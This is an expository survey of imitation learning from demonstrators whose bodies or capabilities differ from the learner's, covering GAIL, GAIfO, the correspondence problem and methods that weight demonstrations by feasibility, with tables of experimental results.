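# Learning from demonstrators whose bodies or capabilities differ from the learner's

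## How a demonstrator can differ from the learner

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods in which a robot or other agent learns to do a task from a recording of a demonstrator doing it. Engineers use these methods when showing a task is easier than programming it or writing a numerical objective for it. Standard methods assume that the same action has the same result for the demonstrator and the learner. That assumption fails when the two have different bodies, controls or abilities, so copying even a good demonstration may not work for the learner.

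*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the failure with a bookshelf. A robot arm with seven joints places a book in the empty left part of a shelf without touching the books on the right. Some of its routes pass over those books and others go around them. An arm that can use only three of the joints then has to learn the task from recordings of these routes. It can follow the routes over the books but not the ones around them. If it imitates the routes around them as closely as its joints allow, it may hit the books.

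The learner can also be more capable than the demonstrator. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick. The arm has six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), but the joystick controls only some of them at a time, so the person has to switch modes to control the others. The recordings therefore show slow motion in separate segments, although the arm could make the whole movement in one sweep. The person knows where the object should go and gets it there, but a learner that copies the recordings faithfully will also be slow, because of the joystick's limits rather than its own.

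In both cases, the demonstrator and learner differ in embodiment. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) use the word broadly in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* to cover an agent's sensors, its body shape, the ways its parts can move and respond to forces, its motors, and the basic controllers that drive them. They point out that embodiment varies even between robots of one design, because of manufacturing tolerances, payloads and calibration, and that it changes over time as actuators wear and sensors drift. A recording from a new robot may fit the same robot poorly some years later.

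### States, actions and dynamics

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A state *s* describes the agent and its surroundings in enough detail that, given the agent's later actions, knowing more about the past would not help predict what happens. For an arm, this might be the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the book. An action *a* is what the agent chooses at each step, such as a motor command. The dynamics p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) give the probability that state *s′* follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A policy π(*a* | *s*) is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

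The task enters through the reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write it as a function of state and action, R(s, a). Work on mismatched agents mostly writes it as a function of two successive states, R(s, s′). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

R(s₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, s₃) + …

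The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Cao and colleagues model the demonstrator and the learner as two Markov decision processes (MDPs) with the same states, reward, starting-state distribution and discount factor, but different actions and dynamics. A step from *s* to *s′* is feasible for the learner if at least one of its actions leads from *s* to *s′*, and a trajectory is feasible if every step in it is. If the dynamics are stochastic, any probability above zero is enough, so even a step that succeeds once in a million attempts counts as feasible.

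The joystick fits the same scheme. Li and colleagues model the actions available to the demonstrator in each state as a subset of the learner's, and the learner need not know which subset. A demonstrator constrained in this way still reaches the right goal and does as well as its controls permit, whereas most research on imperfect demonstrations deals with noise, error or lack of skill.

A demonstrator and a learner can have the same reward but different best behaviors. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, give the example of three cars that must reach a goal as fast as possible without hitting an obstacle. One can turn freely, one can turn only at right angles, and one cannot turn at all. Each has a different best route, and the car that turns freely earns the highest return. Whether a demonstration is optimal therefore depends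 on the agent.

### Cloning, inferring a reward, and adversarial imitation

Behavior cloning is the simplest method. It uses recorded pairs of states and actions to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. Its well-known weakness is covariate shift, in which small errors lead the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. A difference in embodiment adds a more basic problem. The learner may be unable to perform the demonstrated action, as when a command addresses seven joints and the learner has three, or the same action may lead to a different state.

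Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behavior, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to seek a high return. Gammelli and colleagues compare this method with cloning on a robot that learns to drive across a city. Cloning might teach it to turn right at one particular intersection. An inferred reward might capture a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which the robot could apply at intersections the demonstrator never visited. They add that the best policy for the expert may not be the best for an agent with different dynamics or capabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive here mainly because the learner can pursue the reward with its own body.

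Many rewards explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behavior. Every method therefore needs a further rule to pick one reward. The inference also depends on the choice set, the behaviors the demonstrator could have chosen.

Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, without restrictions on the reward, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to copying the demonstrator. If the inferred reward may be any function of state and action, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator's. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The inferred reward therefore reflects the demonstrator's habits as well as its purpose.

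Exact matching is useless in practice, since a few recordings leave most pairs of state and action unvisited. Ho and Ermon therefore settled for an approximate match and borrowed a technique from image generation. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains two models against each other. The learner acts with its current policy and collects pairs of state and action. A classifier, the discriminator D, learns to separate these pairs from the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its pairs look more like the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats. Leaving out a term that favors randomness, the objective is

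min over π, max over D: E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E stands for an average over the pairs of the agent named. In this convention D is close to 1 for pairs that look like the learner's, so the policy gains by lowering log D. The discriminator thus serves as a learned reward, and nobody has to write one by hand.

GAIL still needs the demonstrator's actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, removed that need with a variant named GAIfO, whose discriminator looks at a state and the state after it, (s, s′), in place of a state and an action. As *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) puts the contrast, GAIL matches the two agents' distributions of state-action pairs and GAIfO their distributions of state transitions. Many later papers reverse the labels, so that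 D is close to 1 for the demonstrator's transitions, and use the reward

r = −log(1 − D(s, s′))

A transition that the discriminator rates at 0.9 then earns about 2.3, and one that it rates at 0.1 earns about 0.1.

### Why actions drop out, and what that assumes

Torabi and colleagues' practical motive was that online video shows people doing a very wide range of tasks but does not record the commands that drove their muscles. They also argued on principle that the imitator's actions should have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's, but need not be the same actions. Several policies can produce the same transitions, and on this view it does not matter which of them the learner acquires.

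They kept pairs of successive states rather than single states because a list of visited states may not show which way the agent moved. An agent that runs clockwise around a track visits the same places as one that runs anticlockwise, and only their transitions differ.

The case for state-only demonstrations is even stronger when the demonstrator and learner are mismatched. Cao and colleagues discard the demonstrator's actions because a learner with a different action space cannot imitate them. Cao and Sadigh define the reward over state transitions so that a trajectory's return means the same thing whichever agent produced it.

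This rests on two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator and learner share a state space, which holds easily if the second arm is the same as the first but with some joints disabled. For a human hand and a two-fingered gripper, someone has to choose a description that fits both, such as the position of the object they are moving. The second assumption is that they share a task whose success depends only on how states follow one another. A reward of this form cannot penalize effort itself, because two actions with the same result score the same even if only one strains the motors.

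Dropping actions also creates a problem that did not arise in the original work on GAIfO. Torabi and colleagues gave both agents the same dynamics, so some policy of the learner could always produce the demonstrator's transitions. When the dynamics differ, there may be no such policy. Training still pushes the learner toward the closest distribution it can reach, but a close match does not guarantee success at the task. The three-joint arm that closely follows a route around the books stays near the demonstration at nearly every moment but still fails. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) lists the assumption that the learner can reproduce every expert transition among the main limitations of earlier work. Researchers are still working on this. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) keeps GAIfO's reward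 but, when training the discriminator, weights each demonstrated transition by an estimate of whether the robot can make it.

### Copying movements, effects or goals

These technical choices rest on an older question about what it means for the behavior of two different bodies to match. In *The Correspondence Problem*, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) observed that any talk of imitation presupposes a mapping between demonstrator and imitator. For two animals of the same species, the mapping seems obvious, left arm to left arm and tail to tail, but it is not the only one possible. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn ask whether a person facing a demonstrator who raises her left arm should also raise the left arm or, as in a mirror, the right. Dolphins that imitate people have to map between different body parts, using the tail where the human uses legs.

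Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as two relations, one that pairs states of the two agents and one that pairs sequences of their actions. The second relation pairs sequences because one agent may need several actions to do what the other does in one. Corresponding action sequences that start from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. The correspondence problem is to split the observed behavior into k pieces, find such a correspondence, and have the learner carry out its own version with the smallest possible total error over the pieces.

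What counts as imitation depends on the error measure. If the error is measured only on movements, the result is mimicry. If it is measured only on the resulting states, the result is what animal behavior researchers call emulation. If it depends only on whether the imitator achieves the goal that an observer attributes to the demonstrator, the result is goal emulation. The number k sets how fine the match is, and with k = 1 only the end result counts.

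Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe simulations in which the agents are chess pieces. When a queen zigzags over three moves, a knight can only approximate the path, and how well it does depends on whether it is judged by its path or by its final square. A bishop always stays on the color it starts on, so if the queen finishes on the other color, the bishop cannot match even the final square.

A learner that copies effects can also measure them in different ways. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues recorded a person arranging three blocks on a surface 50 centimeters square, keeping the blocks' positions and orientations but not the person's arm movements. Suppose the person slides a block from the 10-centimeter mark to the 30-centimeter mark, and the learner's block starts at 20. The learner cannot match both the displacement,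 which would put its block at 40, and the final position, which would put it at 30. The researchers separate the question of what to imitate, which the choice of measure largely settles, from the question of how to imitate, which is the correspondence problem itself. The system's designers chose the measure in advance.

More kinds of bodies can learn from a demonstration when the learner copies its goal rather than its movements, but the learner then has more to work out. Ai and colleagues distinguish motion-level transfer, in which the learner keeps the motion or the pattern of contacts and adapts its joint movements to produce it, from strategy-level transfer, in which it reaches the same goal another way. For example, one robot may unfold a garment by shaking it, while another that can't move that fast may do better to unfold it slowly, one part after another. A recording of the shake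 doesn't show the slow method, so the second robot must find it through planning, trial and error, or other experience. It must also have the right goal, which the recording leaves ambiguous because the same motion could be used to shake out dust.

Many engineered correspondences do not account for this. A system that translates everything into motions of the robot's hand assumes that moving the hand correctly is enough to complete the task, and a system that matches contacts assumes that the robot can reproduce them. Cao and Sadigh object more generally that when dynamics differ, there may be no correspondence between the demonstration and the learner.

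### Two errors

A learner with a mismatched demonstrator can try to copy what it cannot do, or it can inherit the demonstrator's limits even though it does not share them. Which danger is greater depends on which trajectories each agent can produce. In the sketch below, each pair of brackets encloses what one agent can do, and in the last line the two pairs overlap.

```
Bookshelf:         [ demonstrator    ( learner )    ]
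Joystick:          ( learner    [ demonstrator ]    )
Partial overlap:   [ demonstrator only  ( both ]  learner only )
```

In the bookshelf case, the demonstrator can do everything the learner can. If they share a reward, the learner's best return cannot exceed the demonstrator's best. The learner may be unable to reproduce some recordings, and the useful ones are those it can reproduce at least closely. There may be none. If the seven-joint arm had always gone around the books, the three-joint arm would have had no feasible route to copy.

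In the joystick case, the demonstrator's set of feasible behaviors lies inside the learner's, so every demonstration passes a feasibility test and the test gives no warning. The learner's best return is at least as high as the demonstrator's and may be much higher, but the demonstrations may not show the behavior that earns it. Dropping the actions from the demonstrations does not help much. Li and colleagues note that GAIfO avoids the mismatch in action spaces but still reproduces transitions like the expert's. Its reward is highest when the discriminator cannot tell the learner from the person with the joystick, so a smooth, quick sweep of the arm would earn less. This error is also easier to miss than a collision with a stack of books, because an arm that takes far longer than it needs still puts the object in the right place.

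People and robots will often fall into the third arrangement, since each can do things that the other cannot. A single recording may then lead to both errors. For example, a person might unfold a sheet with a quick shake and then walk around the table to smooth the far edge. A slow robot with a very long arm, watching this, could not reproduce the shake and would not need to walk. Filtering out infeasible actions would remove the shake but leave the unnecessary walk.

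## Scoring whole demonstrations by replaying them on the learner

Removing infeasible demonstrations requires a way to recognize them, but the learner's dynamics are usually unknown. A simulator that returns the next state for any chosen action helps only a little, because finding an action that produces each recorded step still requires searching a large space of actions. Cao and Sadigh avoided this search by having the learner try to follow each demonstration and measuring how far it strayed. Later in 2021, Cao and colleagues kept this idea but changed how the learner tries to follow the demonstration. Both methods give each whole demonstration a single feasibility score.

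### The replay score

Cao and Sadigh first let the learner act at random in a simulator. The resulting trajectories are feasible by construction and include the learner's actions. They then train an inverse dynamics model, a neural network that takes two successive states and returns the action that leads from the first to the second.

A perfect model could return "None" for an infeasible step, which would give a yes-or-no test. Cao and Sadigh wanted a graded test because a demonstration that the learner can nearly reproduce may still teach it something. Their network therefore always returns an action, which for an infeasible step should be the one that comes closest to reproducing it. Training does not guarantee this, because the learner's random trajectories contain no infeasible steps.

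To score a demonstration ξ, the method puts the simulated learner in the demonstration's first state. At every step, the model receives the learner's current state and the next state of the demonstration, and the learner takes the action that the model returns. The model works from where the learner is, not from where the demonstrator was, so the learner can sometimes recover from a small slip. The replay yields a second trajectory, ξ′. The distance F is the average straight-line (L2) distance between the states of ξ and ξ′ at the same step, and two thresholds turn it into a score:

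```
w_f = 1                                    if F < d_min
w_f = 1 − (F − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)    if F lies between d_min and d_max
w_f = 0                                    if F > d_max
```

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, a distance of 0.2 scores 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

The thresholds allow for the model's errors, which add up over a replay. Cao and Sadigh replay the random trajectories and set d_min to the smallest distance they find. For d_max, they replay the random trajectories while shifting the learner's state slightly at every step, and take the largest distance that results. The engineer has to tune the size of the shift, which determines how closely the learner must be able to follow a demonstration for it to score above zero. They rejected using the largest distance among the demonstrations because it could give a score above zero even to demonstrations the learner has no hope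 of following. They also rejected the largest distance among the unshifted random trajectories because it could exclude useful near misses.

### The return of each demonstration

A feasible demonstration can still be a bad one, so Cao and Sadigh compute a separate optimality score from the demonstration's return. The learner doesn't need to know the reward function, but someone must supply the total return of every demonstration. This is a demanding requirement for imitation learning, which engineers often choose because they have no numerical measure of success.

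Ranking demonstrations by raw return would favor easy starting points. A car that starts one step from its goal earns more than a car that starts far away, even if both drive perfectly, and the learner needs to see both. Cao and Sadigh correct for this by comparing each return η with f_rec(s₀), the highest return of any feasible demonstration that starts close to the same initial state s₀:

w_o = exp(−(η − f_rec(s₀))² / 2σ²)

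The scale σ sets how quickly the score falls. In Cao and Sadigh's driving task σ is 100, so a demonstration that earns 100 less than the best one from the same area scores 0.61, and one that earns 300 less scores 0.01. The correction assumes that nearby starting points are about equally hard. Cao and Sadigh note that this assumption fails if an obstacle separates two neighboring points.

The final weight of a demonstration is the product w_f × w_o. During training, the imitation algorithm samples each recorded step with probability proportional to its demonstration's weight. Because the weights affect only this sampling, they work with almost any imitation method.

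### How much feasibility contributed

Cao and Sadigh tested the product on ten learners in five environments, including a simulated swimmer, a four-legged "ant", a driving task and a Franka Panda robot arm. Each environment had 1,000 demonstrations, which came from a competent policy on the learner's own body, a barely trained policy on the same body, and a competent policy on a different body. Training on the product gave the highest average return for all ten learners.

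The researchers also tried each score alone in the environments where the starting point hardly affects the return. The table gives the average returns after training.

| Learner | No scores | Feasibility only | Return only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, back joint locked | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint locked | 12 | 0 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs near the x-axis | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
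| Ant, legs near the y-axis | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Three-joint arm, simulated | −1,415 | −1,412 | −1,124 | −979 |
| Three-joint arm, real | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

Feasibility alone made little difference, except for one of the ants. The mix of demonstrations explains much of this. In these environments, only 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations showed competent behavior in the learner's own body, while 495 came from the barely trained policy and 495 from the other body. Perfectly filtering out the other body's demonstrations would still leave only 10 good ones among 505. Scoring by return alone has the opposite weakness, because a competent agent with another body earns a high return for behavior the learner cannot produce. Adding feasibility to the return score nearly tripled the return of the x-axis ant, the paper's best evidence that feasibility matters. But it matters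 most when someone can also rate the quality of each demonstration.

Work in a neighboring field supports the same conclusion. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) considers a one-legged hopping robot that learns from recordings of a robot with a larger head. One filter kept the quarter of the recordings whose dynamics fitted the learner best. Another kept the same amount, but selected for both dynamics and the value of the recorded behavior, and the learner did substantially better with it. The dynamics-only filter had discarded expert behavior that would have helped.

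### The tracking score

The weak part of the replay score is the inverse dynamics model. A walking robot that moves at random soon falls over, so its random trajectories contain few examples of walking, and a model trained on them will make poor predictions for a skilled walk. The replay then strays from the demonstration, which gets a low score even though the robot could have followed it. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers both scores, says another method was developed because it is difficult to collect enough transitions.

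In that method, Cao and colleagues train a policy by reinforcement learning to follow the demonstrations. They call the training problem a feasibility MDP. It has the learner's states, actions and dynamics, but its reward at each step is the negative distance between the learner's state and the demonstration's. A learner that follows the demonstration exactly gets a total reward of 0, and any deviation makes the total negative.

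The simplest version starts the learner in a randomly chosen state from a demonstration, lets it take one action, and compares the result with the next recorded state. This would judge each step separately, so one mistake could not affect the steps after it. But it assumes that the learner can get into every recorded state. The seven-joint arm from the bookshelf example can reach around the books in poses that the three-joint arm can never take, so the three-joint arm can't be started in those poses to test its next action.

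Cao and colleagues therefore start the learner only in the first state of a demonstration, which they assume all the agents can share, and let it run for the demonstration's full length. They train one policy for each demonstrator. The score is then

w(ξ) = exp((−E − C) / σ), with E = γd₁ + γ²d₂ + γ³d₃ + …

where d₁ is the distance between learner and demonstration after the first step, d₂ after the second, and so on. The shift C and the scale σ are constants.

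Suppose three demonstrations of equal length have errors E of 0, 0.5 and 3, with a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. Their weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.66 gives the share of training steps that comes from each demonstration, about 60, 37 and 3 percent. Cao and colleagues sample in these proportions because multiplying each step's training loss by its weight wastes computation when a batch consists mostly of low-weight steps.

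In practice they usually set C to the highest total reward of any demonstration, so the best demonstration always scores 1 and the others are scored relative to it. If the errors were 2, 2.5 and 5, C would be −2 and the weights would again be 1, 0.61 and 0.05, even though the learner could not follow any of the three closely. If every demonstrator had carried the book around the stack, the least bad route would still score 1, and you could not tell from the scores that every route was infeasible. The replay score handles this case better because its thresholds come from the learner's own trajectories, so it can give every demonstration a zero.

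The discount factor γ also has a large effect on the score. Once the learner departs from a demonstration, it tends to drift further away, so without a discount every infeasible demonstration would get a huge error and the score would not separate near misses from hopeless cases. Cao and colleagues used 0.9 in all their experiments, which multiplies an error at step 20 by about 0.12 and one at step 50 by about 0.005. The first 20 steps of a long demonstration then carry 88 percent of the total weight, so the score mostly measures whether the learner can follow the beginning. This may be good enough for walking or swimming, where the same movements repeat, but it is riskier for a task like shelving a book, where the difficult part may come at the end. A higher discount factor, which Cao and colleagues advise for agents that move only a little at each step, would reduce the problem.

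Finally, the score depends on the distance measure. On the swimmer, Cao and colleagues got similar results when they summed the absolute differences between states instead of using L2 distance, but worse results with cosine distance, which compares only the direction of a movement and not its size. All of these measure how well the learner matches the recorded states, not whether it completes the task. If the state includes joint angles as well as the position of the book, an arm that carries the book along exactly the right path still scores lower if its posture differs from the recorded one.

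### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Cao and colleagues ran their main tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with four standard simulated bodies. They made different versions of each body by changing one physical property:

- The swimmer's joints had different limits. The learner's back joint could turn only 10 degrees, and the demonstrators' back joints could turn 12, 20 or 100 degrees. One demonstrator had a nearly fixed front joint instead.
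- Walker2d, which has two legs, had different friction under its feet. The learner's friction was 24.9, and the demonstrators' ranged from 0.7 to 19.9.
- HalfCheetah, which has a front and a back leg, had different limits on the force in each leg. The learner had 1 percent of the normal force in its front leg.
- Hopper, which has one leg, had different gravity. The learner's was 15, and the demonstrators' ranged from 2 to 20.

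In each case, two demonstrators were similar to the learner and two were not. For three of the bodies, the data contained 50 demonstrations from each similar demonstrator and 500 from each dissimilar one. For HalfCheetah, the numbers were 25 and 500. The researchers chose these proportions so that imitating every demonstration would not work well. The table below shows average returns over five runs of each experiment, with the demonstrators' returns in their own bodies in the last column.

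| Body | GAIL, no scores | Replay score | Tracking score | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 | 48 | 74 | 106 |
| Walker2d | 261 | 227 | 3,144 | 3,098 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,444 | 2,594 | 2,831 | 3,229 |
| Hopper | 3,010 | 1,916 | 3,330 | 3,460 |

The tracking score came first each time, but its lead was large only in the first Walker2d experiment. Its advantage over the replay score was statistically significant in a second HalfCheetah experiment (p = 0.0037), but not on Swimmer (p = 0.116), in the first HalfCheetah experiment (p = 0.188), or in a second Walker2d experiment in which the learner had low friction (p = 0.297). With only five runs, such tests can easily miss a real difference, so it remains unclear whether the tracking score is generally better. On Hopper, unfiltered imitation came within about 10 percent of the tracking score, while the replay score did much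 worse than no filter at all.

Two other approaches did badly. The method of *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019), which trains the learner to follow the demonstrated states closely without scoring them, earned returns near or below zero on all four bodies. Cao and colleagues suggest that it follows infeasible demonstrations more strictly than GAIL does. They also tried a method that learns a mapping between the two agents' states and actions, which earned 5 on Swimmer. That comparison was hardly fair, because the mapping method needs random trajectories from both agents and had only demonstrations from one.

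For the bookshelf task, the researchers used 43 demonstrations from a seven-joint arm and 5 from the three-joint learner. The tracking score led to higher returns and more successful trials than the other methods, both in simulation and on a real Franka Panda arm, with p-values below one in a million. However, the learner was still far from reliable. Each trial earned 5,000 points for placing the book and lost 10,000 for a collision and one for every step. The average return was 2,746 on the real arm, with a standard deviation of 2,712, and 2,127 in simulation, with a standard deviation of 5,053. The wide spread in simulation suggests that some of those trials ended in collisions.

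It is also hard to tell from the arm experiment how much the arm learned from the other body. Five of the demonstrations came from the learner's own body, and a good filter would rank those first. The researchers compared their method with GAIL, state alignment and the replay score, but not with a learner trained on those five demonstrations alone. The MuJoCo tests give better evidence on this, because in the main settings none of the demonstrators had exactly the learner's dynamics.

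Scoring required relatively little training in simulation. Training a tracking policy took about 5 × 10⁵ steps, compared with about 7 × 10⁷ for the imitation that followed. Even if each of the four demonstrators needed that many steps, scoring would add less than 3 percent. For the arm, tracking took about 5,000 steps and imitation about 26,000, so scoring added about a fifth. Cao and colleagues call this negligible, but it might not be on a physical robot, where each step takes time and may damage something.

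The score can also guide the collection of new data. In another test on Swimmer, the researchers began with one demonstration from each demonstrator, then requested more from those whose demonstrations had scored well. This worked better than requesting equally from everyone, but the difference was not significant.

### When the learner fails to follow

If a learner follows a demonstration closely, the demonstration is feasible for it, or nearly so. If it fails to follow, its body may be incapable of the movement, or its policy may not have learned the movement yet. Both scores treat any failure as if it came from the body.

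*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* reports an experiment in which demonstrations' scores changed greatly during training. The learner was a point moving on a plane, and its speed limit was known, so the researchers knew exactly which demonstrations were feasible. Their method scores single steps by how closely they resemble what the learner has already done. Feasible demonstrations averaged 0.14 after 100 rounds of training and 0.92 after 3,000, while infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14. A score of 0.14 could therefore belong to a feasible demonstration early in training or an infeasible one late in training. Cao and colleagues compute their scores once, before imitation begins, so a demonstration that scores low cannot score higher later.

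Another weakness is that their tracking policy chooses actions from the learner's current state alone, with no input indicating which demonstration to follow. If two demonstrations start in the same state but pass an obstacle on different sides, one policy cannot follow both, even if the learner could follow either. At least one feasible demonstration will then get a low score. Training a separate policy for each demonstrator avoids some of these conflicts, but not those between demonstrations from the same demonstrator.

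In *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this objection and retested both scores. They were proposing a competing method, but the team included Cao, so not all of them were outsiders. They tested 14 mixtures of similar and dissimilar demonstrators, using HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each score beat plain GAIL in four of the 14 mixtures. In the other ten, the learner would have earned more on average with no filter.

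The results were uneven, as those on Hopper show. With equal numbers of demonstrations from all four demonstrators, GAIL earned 2,926 and the tracking score 2,947. With ten times as many from the dissimilar demonstrators as from the similar ones, GAIL fell to 2,137 while the tracking score earned 2,791. With 25 times as many, both earned between 1,000 and 1,100. The replay score earned less than GAIL in all three mixtures.

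The most informative results come from HalfCheetah, where the learner had full force in both legs and every demonstrator had a lower limit in one leg, in two cases only 5 percent of normal. An agent with a higher force limit can always push less hard, so if force was the only difference, the learner could have reproduced every demonstration. A correct feasibility score would then have weighted them all equally, and the result would have matched plain GAIL. Plain GAIL earned between 2,201 and 2,882 in the four mixtures, while weighting by the tracking score earned between 247 and 1,613. Since the learner was physically able to reproduce every demonstration, the score's errors must have come from training.

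Qiu and colleagues tested the tracking score under arguably harder conditions than its designers had intended. In their problem, nobody knows which demonstrator made which recording, so they could not use a separate policy for each demonstrator. Large collections of robot data, the main reason for wanting such a score, may well lack that information too.

Better training data for the inverse dynamics model did not solve the problem either. Cao and Sadigh had suggested collecting the data with a policy trained to imitate all the demonstrations, instead of with random motion. When Qiu and colleagues tried this, the average return rose in seven of the 14 mixtures and fell in the other seven.

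### What the filter removes

One part of a demonstration may be impossible for the learner while the rest is useful. Both methods give every step in a demonstration the same weight, so one bad part can lead the learner to neglect the rest. Cao and colleagues defend this by arguing that their imitation algorithm learns from complete trajectories, so a demonstration with a harmful segment is no use to it. Cao and Sadigh argue that the most important steps also appear in other demonstrations that score well.

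Neither argument is fully convincing. Cao and colleagues use GAIfO in MuJoCo. Its discriminator compares individual transitions, and their own method samples individual transitions to train it, so it could use a different weight for each step. They didn't do this because fair weights for individual steps are hard to compute, since an early mistake makes all the later steps look worse. Cao and Sadigh's argument depends on which demonstrations are available. If everyone who folds a sheet starts with the same quick shake, all the folding that follows will get a low weight when the learner is a slow robot.

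Filtering can also change what goal the demonstrations seem to show. Suppose people put half of their cups on a high shelf and half on a low one, and a robot with a short arm gives the high-shelf demonstrations an average score of 0.1 and the low-shelf ones 0.9. If the demonstrations are equally long, 90 percent of the steps the robot trains on will show cups going to the low shelf. If the robot can't reach the high shelf at all, it loses no skill it could have used, but it may put every cup on the low shelf as if people wanted that. If it could reach the high shelf another way, such as by driving closer first, the filter has removed most of the evidence that it should try.

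Filtering demonstrations by how well they fit the learner's body is a form of selection bias, because the fit may be related to the goal, the starting point or the difficulty of the task. Cao and Sadigh found in their experiments that scoring demonstrations by raw return favored starting points close to the goal. In the slower of their two driving tasks, the learner trained with these scores earned a return of −4,812, against −654 when they corrected the scores for the starting point. They did not make a similar correction to the feasibility score, so the learner's training data will include few demonstrations from starting points where it struggles to follow any demonstrator. Requesting more data from the highest-scoring demonstrators would make the imbalance worse.

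Neither set of experiments could reveal a bias in goals, because all the agents in each environment had the same task. Cao's thesis also rules out the problem by explicitly assuming that, once the filter has removed everything far from feasible, the remaining demonstrations are enough to learn an optimal policy. Whether they are enough depends on the data and cannot be determined from the feasibility scores alone.

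A discarded demonstration may still contain useful information. Even the seven-joint arm's routes around the stack end with the book where the three-joint arm should put it. Discarding the whole demonstration for its low score removes this goal along with the route.

### When the demonstrator is the more restricted one

Neither feasibility score would make much difference for the arm that learns from a person with a joystick. With an accurate inverse dynamics model or a well-trained tracking policy, every demonstration would score close to 1, so the arm would train on nearly the same mix of demonstrations as it would without a filter.

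Cao and Sadigh's optimality score would not help much either. It compares each demonstration with the best one from a similar starting point, rather than with the best the learner could do. If everyone used the same joystick, the quickest of the slow demonstrations would score 1 and become the standard for the others. In a mixed collection, a few recordings from a less restricted demonstrator could raise that standard, but the score still only compares behaviors that somebody has already shown.

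Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit at the end of their paper. They write that their method filters out demonstrations that are far from feasible but does not solve the problem of learning from feasible but suboptimal ones, which arise "especially when the ability of the demonstrator is more restricted than the imitator."

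## Scoring clusters of demonstrations and single steps

Scoring a demonstration as a whole means discarding its useful parts along with those that are impossible for the learner. The score is also unreliable when demonstrators take different routes, because one tracking policy cannot follow them all. Qiu and colleagues therefore sorted the demonstrations into clusters before scoring them. Instead of scoring whole demonstrations, other researchers let the learner skip or give less weight to individual steps that it cannot reproduce.

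### Clusters of similar demonstrations

Demonstrators with different bodies or surroundings tend to solve a task in different ways. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, a car has to drive past two obstacles. The demonstrators faced obstacles of different widths, and one of them drove five times as fast as the learner can. Only some of their routes would work for the learner, and others would take it into an obstacle. The tracking policy has trouble with multiple routes, and Qiu and colleagues also criticized it for having to learn each demonstration in order. It can't be properly trained to match the fiftieth state until it can match the first 49, which makes training slow and inaccurate.

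Their own method starts by grouping demonstrations that follow a similar course. Demonstrations vary in length, so comparing them state by state does not work. Qiu and colleagues instead take two samples of 15 or 20 states from each demonstration and train a neural network to convert every sample into a list of 128 numbers. Training pushes the lists for two samples from the same demonstration together and the lists for samples from different demonstrations apart, a technique called contrastive learning. Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of cluster centers, assigns each sample to the nearest one, and minimizes

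contrastive loss + (λ/2) × ‖F(ξ) − c‖²

where F(ξ) is the list of numbers for sample ξ and c is the center of its cluster. The contrastive loss drives any two demonstrations apart, even if they take the same route, and the other term draws them back together. Qiu and colleagues set λ to 0.01. Values from 0.003 to 0.1 worked well, but above 1 the returns fell sharply, mainly because almost all the demonstrations ended up in one or two clusters.

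They then train a separate GAIL learner and discriminator on each cluster. The discriminator's output D is high for transitions that look like the learner's and low for those that only the demonstrators make. After training, D becomes the score of each demonstrated transition, which Qiu and colleagues call its transferability. For an ideal discriminator,

D(s, s′) = p_learner(s, s′) / (p_learner(s, s′) + p_cluster(s, s′))

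where each p is how often the transition occurs in the learner's behavior or in the cluster. A transition that makes up 2 percent of both scores 0.5, and one that the learner never makes scores 0. These scores determine how often each transition appears in the training of a final policy, which learns from all the clusters together.

A learner trained on all the demonstrations at once might settle on one route. Its discriminator would then give low scores to all the other routes, including those the learner could have taken. Training a separate learner for each cluster tests each route separately. In the driving task, scoring transitions without clustering worked better than imitating all the demonstrations, and clustering first improved the result further.

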